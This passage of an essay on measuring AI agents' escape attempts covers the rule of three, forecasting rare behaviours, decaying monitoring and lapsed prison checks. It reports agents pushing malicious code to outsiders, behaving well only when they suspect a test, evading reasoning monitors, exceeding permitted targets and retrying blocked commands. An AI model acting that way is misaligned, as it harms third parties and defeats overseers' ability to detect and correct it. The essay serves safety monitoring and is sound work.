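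Much of Butler and Finelli's paper concerns the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Inputs that are hard for one programmer to handle tend to be hard for others. An operator with two monitors should expect their failures to overlap in a similar way, particularly if both are language models reading the same log. If each monitor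 misses 10% of attempts, both would miss the same attempt 1% of the time if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they had the same blind spots.

Littlewood and Strigini think that combining all the evidence gives somewhat more confidence, but not dramatically more. They also suggest designing systems so that nobody has to rely on a tiny failure rate. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed in tests, and the industry also used separate safety mechanisms. Operators of AI agents can similarly plan on a base rate of escape attempts no lower than they can demonstrate, and keep valuable credentials out of the agents' reach so that most attempts would achieve little.

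Another solution, from Kaur, is to use tests that provoke the behaviour. If a test would draw an attempt from a badly behaved model 90% of the time and from a well-behaved one 10% of the time, one clean result provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would at a harm rate of one in 1,000. These percentages are invented, and the second is hard to know in practice. If a test draws attempts from good and bad models equally often, a pass gives no information. A model that recognises the test may also behave well only while it is being tested.

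### What breaks the formula

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, that they all have the same base rate, and that inspection could already have detected any attempt. Agents' logs often violate all three assumptions.

**Clustered runs.** Attempts come in groups. Anthropic's first six affected runs, for example, belonged to three incidents. Suppose the operator's 16,000 effective inspections cover only 200 different tasks, with 80 inspections for each. If the task alone decides whether an agent makes an attempt, the operator has examined only 200 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from one in 5,300 to one in 67. For weaker clustering, statisticians divide the number of inspections by *1 + (m − 1) × r*, where *m* is the number per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. If *r* is 0.1, the 16,000 inspections count as about 1,800, and the bound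 is one in 600. The operator can't estimate *r* from a record with no attempts, so it has to borrow a value from precursors or from someone else's incidents.

Published test results have the same weakness. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' claims of zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, and Anthropic's counted tasks, with the model having 30 tries at each. Neither count can be used as *n*. If a developer reports "0%" without giving the number of trials or explaining how it rounded, nobody can calculate a bound.

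**Progress between runs.** An escape may take several steps, and a failed try may leave progress that later tries can build on. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which testers give an agent ten tries at each step and it fails all 40. With 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of finishing the task in deployment stays at or below 1% for at least 169 tries if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only ten if it keeps the steps it has completed. Agents that leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach, are probably closer to the second case. Both figures assume that the agent never gets better at a step than it was in the test.

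**Changing models.** Software engineers know that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a program needs a new period of fault-free running after each one. An agent likewise needs a new record after a change to its model, instructions or tools. If only 4,000 of the operator's 16,000 effective inspections were of the current model, the bound for that model is one in 1,300. Discarding the older 12,000 may be too strict when the change was small, but there is no formula for how much weight to give them. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain part of that.

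Restarting the count can also mislead. Suppose the true base rate is one in 1,000, and an operator wants 3,000 clean effective inspections in a row but makes a trivial fix and starts again each time it finds an attempt. Each new series has a 5% chance of being clean by luck, so within 14 series the operator has about an even chance of getting a clean one and wrongly concluding that the rate is below one in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem. Its method calculates an upper bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testers have not seen before. The bound stays valid however often they check it, so they can stop once it falls below a threshold fixed in advance. The method requires test inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't help with a system that changes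 during testing.

Some attempts are discovered only months later, so recent runs should count for less. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and organisations can take far longer to discover human insiders. If an attempt from the past 12 weeks is only half as likely to have been discovered by now as it is to be discovered eventually, the operator should count those weeks at half. Its 40-week record then contains 13,600 effective inspections instead of 16,000, which raises the upper bound by about 18%. For a deployment that is only 12 weeks old, the same correction doubles the upper bound.

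A bound calculated from test runs may not hold in deployment. Williams and colleagues measured how large the error can be. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the replies. After release, they counted again in real use. For GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward a model gets in training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, especially in the tools the model could use. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

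An agent depends on its tools far more than a chatbot does, so a 21-fold error is a sensible warning for anyone who takes a bound from a test set-up. An error that large would raise the bound from one in 5,300 to about one in 250. Tests with invented tasks could produce even larger errors, because models recognise them as tests more often.

### Forecasting from small tests

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from a clean test by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. A language model's answers to the same query vary, so any query has some probability of producing a given behaviour, even if the answer the tester saw was harmless. They call this the query's elicitation probability. For some behaviours they could calculate it from the probabilities the model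 assigns to words, and for others they had to repeat the query many times to estimate it.

At deployment most of the danger comes from the few worst queries, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. The forecast goes as follows:

1. Take a test set of, say, 1,000 queries and find the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *−ln(−ln p)*, which rises as *p* rises.
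3. Keep the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is (one query in 1,000, one in 500 and so on).
4. Extend the line to the rarity that matters at deployment, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and on a straight line each further tenfold increase in the number of queries divides it by 1.5 again. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, so a behaviour that nobody would see in the test could appear fairly readily at full scale.

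Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also tried multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere, the last of which is close to an escape attempt. The average error in the worst-case probability on these questions was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model's answers to such questions may have little to do with what an agent does when it has a command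 line.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't account for new uses of the model or users who adapt their attacks. It also assumes that the worst scores follow the straight line and that ten of them are enough to fit it. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue beyond a thousandfold increase, but they never checked a forecast that far out.

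Later work has mostly tried to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, then corrected for the alteration by weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could greatly change the risk. With Llama-3.1-8B, one query had a harm probability of about one in seven million, while a paraphrase had one in 700. A forecast based on a test set containing only the first wording would be badly misleading. The method requires access to the model's weights,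 which most companies that deploy agents lack.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten reaches a first level of severity, and one in ten of those reaches a second, then one in 100 of all prompts reaches the second. The method searches near the worst prompts at each level, and it estimated small probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations, including on GPT-5.4. The behaviour measured was excessively long or repetitive output. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the paper warns against reading the results as rates in real use.

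None of these studies forecast real escape attempts by agents over a long run. An operator could try this by replaying 1,000 tasks in a sandbox, 100 times each, for a total of 100,000 runs, and recording how often each task leads to an attempt. The forecast would need at least ten tasks with a rate above zero, because a probability of zero has an infinitely low score, and a line can't be fitted to that. If no replay produces an attempt, the operator can count and forecast precursors instead, which are more common. Otherwise it has only the rule of three, with *n* much closer to the number of tasks (1,000) than to the number of runs (100,000).

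## Why effort that follows past attempts decays and stops learning

The upper bound on the base rate falls only as effective inspections accumulate. If an operator inspects less the longer its record stays clean, effective inspections accumulate ever more slowly, and with a common kind of cutback their total never passes a fixed limit. As the total nears that limit, the operator learns almost nothing from further clean years.

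### The decay rule

Suppose that each week the operator moves its coverage part of the way towards a target, and that the target is proportional to the number of attempts it has just detected:

*new coverage = (1 − α) × old coverage + α × k × detections*

Here α is a fraction between 0 and 1 that sets how fast coverage adjusts, and *k* is the coverage that the operator thinks one detection a week justifies. Few organisations would write this rule down as a policy, but a manager who trims the monitoring budget after every quiet review is following much the same rule.

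With no detections, the second term is zero and coverage shrinks by the same proportion every week. If it starts at *c*, then after *t* weeks it is

*c × (1 − α)ᵗ*

With *N* runs a week and a detection probability of *d*, the weekly effective inspections form a geometric series, and even an endless one has a finite sum:

*total effective inspections = N × c × d ÷ α*

Putting this total into the rule of three, and converting the rate into attempts per week, gives the lowest upper bound that the record can ever reach:

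*attempts per week that can never be ruled out ≈ 3 × α ÷ (c × d)*

An operator with 10,000 runs a week might start more cautiously than before, by inspecting half of them. If it notices half of the attempts in the runs it inspects, and α is 0.1, it carries out 2,500 effective inspections in the first week and can never carry out more than 25,000 in total. Its record can therefore never rule out a rate of 1.2 attempts a week.

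| Weeks with no detections | Coverage under the decay rule | Upper bound under the decay rule (attempts a week) | Upper bound with constant 50% coverage (attempts a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 3.2% | 1.3 | 0.46 |
| 52 | 0.2% | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 104 | 0.0009% | 1.2 | 0.12 |

With constant coverage, the figure falls to 1.2 in ten weeks and keeps falling. With the decay rule, it levels off at 1.2, so even an unlimited number of clean weeks would provide no more evidence than ten weeks of inspection at the starting level. Under that rule, the operator inspects about 21 runs a week after a year and about one run every 11 weeks after two years.

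A smaller α improves the limit but doesn't remove it. At α = 0.01, the operator would still be inspecting 30% of runs after a year, and the bound would eventually level off at 0.12 attempts a week.

The operator may also never find out that it was wrong. If agents make one attempt a week from the start, there is about an 8% chance that the operator never detects any of them. The danger is greater if the agents change after the operator has cut inspections. Suppose the operator
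switches to a new model after a year with no detected attempts, and the new model makes ten attempts a week. The operator will make only about 104 more effective inspections, ever, so there is about a 90% chance that it never detects an attempt by the new model.

### A few detections may not stop the decline

The rule often doesn't correct itself once the operator detects something, because the number of detections depends on coverage. Suppose agents make ten attempts a week and the operator sets *k* at 5%, so that each weekly detection justifies inspecting one run in 20. At 50% coverage, the operator detects 2.5 attempts a week on average, which justifies coverage of only 12.5%. The operator cuts back, detects fewer attempts, and cuts back again. On average, coverage falls by 7.5% a week and ends the year below 1%, even though the agents still make ten attempts a week.

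With these settings, the threshold is 40 attempts a week. Above it, detections justify more coverage than the operator has, and coverage tends to rise until it reaches 100%. Below it, coverage tends to fall towards zero, so an operator with 30 attempts a week ends up with as little monitoring as an operator with none. The rule drives coverage to one extreme or the other instead of settling at a level that suits the number of attempts.

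Coverage can fall without the total number of effective inspections levelling off. If coverage in week *t* were 50% divided by the square root of *t*, it would be down to 7% after a year, but the operator would have carried out about 32,600 effective inspections by then, and the total would keep growing without limit. If coverage were 50% divided by *t*, the total would also have no limit, but it would take about 240 years to reach 25,000. A random floor, meaning a minimum share of runs inspected at random whatever the record, also keeps the total growing and is easier to manage.

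### When a learner stops too early

Rothschild (1974) described an early version of this problem in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. (A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers and unknown odds.) A shop can charge either of two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. It sees every sale, the odds never change, and it values profit now above profit later. The shop may settle permanently on the worse price even if it follows the best possible policy. A run of bad luck at the better price can lower the shop's estimate so far that another trial no longer seems worth the cost, and the estimate can't recover without one. Two shops with identical customers can therefore end up charging different prices permanently.

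Rothschild's shop weighs the cost of another trial against the possible gain and, given what it knows, is right to stop experimenting. The decay rule makes no such comparison, so this result gives a manager little support for cutting back. The rule sets the same coverage whether an attempt would destroy an hour's work or the customer database. The shop also still sees its sales at the price it has chosen, while an operator that has stopped inspecting sees almost nothing.

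A problem that computer scientists call apple tasting is a closer match. A taster decides which apples to taste, and can find out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. If runs are the apples, the operator learns of its mistake when it inspects a clean run, but never when it skips a run that contained an attempt.

In *Apple Tasting* (2000), Helmbold, Littlestone and Long compared such a learner with one that is told the truth about every item. They assumed that some fixed rule, from a family known in advance, sorts the items perfectly. A learner with full information can then often stop making mistakes after a limited number. For hard enough problems, a learner that must taste to find out makes a number of mistakes that grows with the square root of the number of items, or roughly 100 in 10,000 items and 1,000 in a million. Its error rate still falls towards zero, but only because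 it keeps tasting apples that it predicts are bad. The decay rule gives up these inspections, which the learning depends on.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Tasting: Combinatorial Dimensions and Minimax Rates*, showed how well learning can work when no rule sorts the items perfectly. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that when a perfect rule exists, the learner does not need to choose any tastings at random. This result helps only if the items do not respond to being tasted. An agent, or an outsider planting instructions for one, might learn a predictable schedule. Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, study a version in which the people being judged, such as loan applicants, change what they submit in order to be accepted.

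All of this work assumes that a taste reveals the truth. With a detection probability of 50%, half of the bad apples taste fine.

### Sending inspectors where they have already found something

An operator also has to divide its inspections between settings, such as coding runs and test runs. If it bases this division on past detections too, it creates a second kind of feedback, which *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses for police patrols. The paper models software that sends officers to areas where they have recorded crime before.

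Their model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Officers discover crime at its true rate in whichever area they visit, crime does not respond to patrols, and the police keep only a count. These are generous assumptions, and the model still goes wrong:

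- If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely.
- If a patrol meets a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, then in the long run all patrols go to the second area.
- If residents also report crimes, the error shrinks but does not vanish. For the two busiest areas of Oakland, California, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. It received 100% in simulations without residents' reports. With reports and discoveries weighted equally, the formula from the paper gives about 60%.

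In the AI case, residents' reports would correspond to complaints from outside organisations, which, as Anthropic's incidents showed, may never come.

Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If police spend 90% of their days in one area, they should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there. Counting every incident but dividing by the chance of a patrol there has a similar effect. In simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true split. An operator with some detections should likewise divide each setting's detections by its coverage before comparing settings. This doesn't help an operator with no detections, because zero divided by any coverage is still zero.

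The policing model is less severe than the decay rule in one way, because the number of patrols never falls and a day without a discovery leaves the basic urn unchanged. An operator that follows the decay rule also reduces its total effort, and treats every quiet week as a reason to do so.

### Agents that suspect a test

The base rate of escape attempts, treated so far as a fixed number that the operator fails to learn, may depend on how closely the operator watches. If agents behave better when they suspect that someone is checking, a rate measured under close inspection will be too low once the operator cuts oversight.

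Suppose agents attempt to escape in one in 1,000 runs when they suspect nothing, and never when they are suspicious. While approval prompts and blocked actions make them suspicious in 90% of runs, the operator's 10,000 weekly runs contain one attempt. If suspicion falls to 10% of runs as those signs disappear, the weekly total rises to nine. By then coverage may be 0.2%, and the operator would detect about one attempt every two years even without further cuts.

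Nobody has measured this effect for different levels of monitoring. The evidence is about a related question, whether models act differently when they think they are in a test. The most detailed evidence comes from AISI's replay of its July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each model had a permitted target and a history of failed efforts to reach it. The researchers tested whether the model would try to get in through a stranger's software project instead, as Mythos 5 had done in July.

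| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
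| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look far safer, but they were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether a model stays within its instructions. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues read the logs of the replayed incident and concluded that models that suspect such a test generally do not attack. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from models getting better at spotting tests rather than behaving better.

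GPT-5.5 made no attempts in 500 runs. By the rule of three, that gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its attempt rate, or higher if the five runs of each scenario resemble one another. But the model mostly held back because it had met or expected practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The bound might not hold if a change removed those obstacles, or if a successor were better at getting round them.

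Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. By comparison, Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of traffic from internal use. An operator that takes a base rate from tests may therefore not know whether that rate is too high or too low.

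Asking a model about an attack is no substitute for testing whether it attacks. The researchers also restarted the original July task from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and did was clear in only three.

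OpenAI's models also seem to be growing more aware of tests. In November 2026 the company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report on its newest models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on most alignment tests were about the same. Mowshowitz considers this a loss of ground, arguing that tests become more misleading as models learn to spot them. The worry is reasonable, but unchanged scores do not prove it.

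### Perhaps newer models simply behave better

Developers have a more hopeful explanation, which is that training works. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions across its alignment tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer Claude models behave better because of training or because they are aware of being tested.

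AISI's results give some support for this. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, which is what a developer would hope to see. The drop from 60% to 1% or less is also very large, and better training could easily account for part of it.

OpenAI's and AISI's tests rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test (0% against 48%) and worse in AISI's (32% against 7%). Astra may have recognised that OpenAI's test was assessing its conduct and behaved well, or recognised AISI's internet as fake and behaved badly, or the two tests may measure different things. In any of these cases, an operator could not assume that either Astra's 0% or its 32% would hold in its own deployment.

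One way to separate the explanations is to look only at runs in which a model voiced no suspicion of being tested. Opus 5.5's clean result in 300 runs gives an upper bound of 1%. If it had voiced suspicion in 200 of them, the other 100 would give an upper bound of 3%. Even that would be too low if the model sometimes noticed the test without mentioning it, as Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra did.

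A clean record under close monitoring is compatible with both explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. If training has improved the models, the low rate should persist after the operator cuts monitoring. If the models have become better at noticing tests, the rate may rise just as the operator loses the means to detect it.

Observed misbehaviour can still be a useful signal. The research group EleutherAI has built a mathematical model of a future in which AI systems do much of the work of building and overseeing their successors. In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises along with actual misbehaviour, even though uncooperative systems weaken the oversight. But every path that ends well has a counterpart that looks almost the same and ends badly. The model relies on many rough estimates, so its results are better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

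### When effort can follow the base rate

Many organisations rightly set effort by past events. Suppose 300 of the operator's runs crash every week. The software logs every crash whether or not anyone is looking, and crashes are no more likely when the support team is away. If the number rises to 400, the operator should assign more engineers. If it falls to 100, the operator can move some elsewhere.

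Setting effort by past counts works for crashes because they are frequent. If there are about 300 crashes a week, chance alone typically moves the count by about 17, so a rise of 100 stands out. With an average of 0.4 detected escape attempts a week, about 67% of weeks have none, and 45% would still have none if attempts doubled, so the operator would need months to notice the change.

Visibility matters just as much. The number of crashes logged does not depend on how many engineers are on duty, so cutting staff can't make the log look cleaner. The count of escape attempts would be equally reliable only if the operator inspected every run with a method that misses very little. An operator that inspects every run with a detection probability of 89%, the figure for Anthropic's classifier, comes fairly close for the kinds of attempt the classifier recognises. It could safely use the detections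 to decide how many people investigate them, as long as it keeps the classifier on.

Finally, past events are a good guide to how much monitoring is needed only if their source does not react to the monitoring. Crashes don't react, but agents might, and people who plant instructions for agents have good reason to look for unmonitored deployments. Where the other side can respond, the theory of inspection games is a better way to set the amount of monitoring, and it does not need a base rate.

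Some precursors meet the first two conditions. For example, a sandbox can automatically log each connection it refuses, and refusals may be common enough to count. The operator can spend more or less time on refusals as their number rises or falls. But a fall in refusals is not a reason to inspect fewer runs, because an agent that has found another way out also stops triggering them.

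## How checks lapsed in prisons and organisations with clean records

Under the decay rule, somebody decides to cut coverage, and the cut shows up in a budget. Checks can also lapse without anyone deciding to cut them. They stay on the rota and staff still sign for them, but nobody does them. Official inquiries into prison escapes describe this in unusual detail, because investigators could compare the checks staff had recorded with what prisoners were doing at the time.

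### Clinton, 2015

On the night of 5 June 2015 two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, New York. Governor Andrew Cuomo wrongly called it the first breakout since 1865. Grondahl's *Dozens escaped Dannemora prison before Richard Matt and David Sweat* used a typed list in the state archives to show that nearly 70 prisoners had escaped between 1914 and 1922. Most had walked away from the farm or from road gangs, but a dozen got out from inside the walls. State officials then claimed only that nobody had escaped before from the maximum-security part, and a historian of the region accepted this in WAMC's *Prison Historian Discusses Dannemora's Prisoner Escape Annals*. Escapes from the boiler room, the chapel and the hospital wing seem to contradict that claim. Local people believed in the clean record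 anyway. A former state official whose father had worked at the prison told Grondahl that the 150 years without a breakout spoke for themselves.

New York's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, reported a year after the escape that Sweat had been out of his cell on 85 nights over about three months. Officers should have made more than 400 checks in that time, and any one of them, done properly, would have shown that he was gone.

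| Check | What the Inspector General found |
|---|---|
| Searches at the front gate | Officers did not search employees' bags and did not use the metal detectors regularly |
| Night counts | Officers did them badly or not at all, and signed records saying they had done them |
| Cell searches | Rare and hurried. A recorded search on 21 March 2015 missed a large hole in the wall of a 48-square-foot cell |
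| Patrols of tunnels and catwalks | Almost never done |

These findings come from WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) and *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016), and from WBFO's *NYS prisons blasted in Inspector General report* (2016). The WBFO story adds that one guard spent his working days reading instead of inspecting cells.

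The rule of three can also set an upper limit on the probability that a check detects an attempt, if the attempt is known to have been under way. On paper, Clinton checked on Sweat about five times a night, yet no check found his escape attempt on more than 400 occasions. The detection probability of a single check was therefore probably below 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%. The true limit is higher, because the same officers, with the same habits, were responsible for many of the checks.

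An auditor who relied on the signed sheets would have concluded that Clinton did all its checks. If the imaginary operator's reviewers likewise sign for 500 inspections a week but do only 50, its 16,000 clean effective inspections are really 1,600, and the upper bound on the base rate rises from one in 5,300 to one in 530.

A skipped count is hard to notice because the number written down is usually right. On almost any night a real count would have found everyone in bed, so an officer who copied down the expected number from a chair recorded the same figure as a colleague who walked the landing. Over a long clean record there were thousands of nights when skipping the count would have done no harm, and each skipped count made the next one easier to skip.

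Supervisors already knew a good deal about the problems. The report, quoted by Seven Days, described lapses that were "longstanding and widely known". Managers put Joyce Mitchell, the civilian employee who smuggled in tools, in charge of a tailor shop even though she already had a reputation for being too close to prisoners. Her supervisor said staff shortages and production pressure left no choice, WTSP reports. State officials also had documented allegations about Mitchell and Sweat but did not act on them, according to Courthouse News. The department had also had a similar escape in 2003, when two murderers broke out of its maximum-security prison at Elmira.

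The Inspector General mainly blamed complacency, but other causes are also plausible. The guards' union asked for more investment in training and technology, and a state senator pointed to years of cutbacks. The department's internal investigators were often former guards who did not like to criticise old colleagues. The clean record probably helped these problems continue, but the inquiry could not measure how much.

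### Whitemoor and Parkhurst

Two British inquiries of the 1990s show more clearly what people believed before an escape. In September 1994 six prisoners, five of them members of the IRA, broke out of a special unit at Whitemoor, a high-security prison in Cambridgeshire. Sir John Woodcock, a former chief inspector of police forces, led the inquiry. Mills (1994) reports in *IRA escape a 'disaster waiting to happen'* that Woodcock identified two beliefs behind the failures: staff thought the unit was escape-proof, and they feared that confronting the prisoners would start a riot.

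Whitemoor was only three years old, so its reputation came more from its fences and walls than from its history. Its case closely resembles that of an operator that trusts a new sandbox. Belief in the prison's security weakened its checks. After a visitor complained, the prison stopped compulsory rub-down searches of visitors in 1992, and officials and a minister passed the question back and forth for 17 months. Staff let prisoners hang curtains over the windows of a room that officers were meant to watch. One prisoner kept about 300 possessions in 23 boxes, which helps to explain why officers did not finish their searches. These details come from an account of Woodcock's report in the London Review of Books. The account also lists serious warning signs from the four months before the escape, when the prison's escape record was still clean, including at least 17 assaults on officers, nine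 fires and an attempted hostage-taking.

There were also warnings. *Staff at Semtex prison knew of security failings* (Mills, 1994) reported that senior staff had known of major failings for a month. Woodcock thought that Judge Stephen Tumim, the chief inspector of prisons, had been fairly uncritical of the unit, but The Independent reported that inspectors had warned that the unit was out of control in a report from that July, which was still unpublished at the time of the escape.

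Three prisoners escaped from Parkhurst, on the Isle of Wight, in January 1995, two weeks after Woodcock's report came out. General Sir John Learmont's inquiry found that ten men had gone to the sports hall and only seven had come back, and that nobody had noticed. Ward (1995), in *'Chapter of errors' led to Parkhurst escape*, reports that the staff who should have been watching the camera screens were untrained and had other duties. An earlier internal inquiry found cameras pointing the wrong way, according to Mills (1995), in *Prison service errors blamed for escapes*.

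Parkhurst's governor had warned headquarters of a possible escape and had even predicted the likely route, so complacency at the prison itself does not explain the escape. Mills's *Escape inquiry puts blame on Prison Service failings laid bare by escape* reports that headquarters repeatedly refused requests from him and his predecessors for perimeter sensors and other equipment costing about £420,000. Judge Tumim had also written to the head of the Prison Service about Parkhurst's security on 7 October 1994, three months before the escape, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. The Home Secretary, Michael Howard, later told the Commons that he had asked for a full report and that the head of the service had assured him that all of Tumim's recommendations had been carried out (Hansard, 1995). Like a signed count sheet, that assurance did not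 prove that the work had been done.

Woodcock and Learmont each concluded that the escape he investigated could have happened at any time with the same chance of success. If so, the earlier months without an escape reflected how often prisoners tried, and were very little evidence of how well each prison could stop them.

Similar failures occurred in more recent cases, but with different causes. Daniel Khalife escaped from Wandsworth prison in London in September 2023. The official investigation, which again found failures in searching and counting, had finished by January 2024, but the government withheld the details for another two years because of criminal proceedings and security, according to Hansard (2026). A separate audit found 81 points of failure, and the Great Yarmouth Mercury reported that almost half the staff had been in the job for less than a year. Inexperience may matter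 more there than complacency after a long quiet period. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Justice (DOJ OIG) found that four men were gone from a federal prison camp in Beaumont, Texas, for more than 12 hours, even though there were three counts that night.

The ability to respond decays too, because people are bad at procedures they never use. When Parkhurst's staff finally began their search, their radios and torches had flat batteries and their maps were illegible photocopies. The California Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's Processes and Procedures* (2024) found that after several escapes, commanders had skipped required steps, such as notifying particular units. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem in June and July 2026, when they saw the alerts and let the tests carry on or resume.

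### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for one way in which standards slip. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber rings sealed these joints, and the design allowed for no damage to them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and judged the margin still safe, and the shuttle flew again. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and the range of damage they accepted grew.

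She argued that the engineers followed NASA's procedures and that each new tolerance went through a formal review, although her account is often retold as a story about people breaking rules. Whitemoor's suspended searches are a good example of what she described, since officials discussed them for months and every week without trouble made the suspension look more normal. Clinton's faked counts are a poor example because faking them broke the rules.

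Shuttle managers also read too much into a clean record. Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers tended to say about one in 100. The shuttles had flown 24 times without such a loss. By the exact version of the rule of three, that record rules out only loss rates above about 12%.

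The same thing could happen with agents in a few small steps. An agent retries a blocked command with a different option, and a reviewer opens a ticket. By the tenth case, the team has labelled it "known behaviour". A month later, someone filters out these alerts because they make more interesting events harder to spot. If an agent later gets through by retrying a blocked command, the filter removes that alert too.

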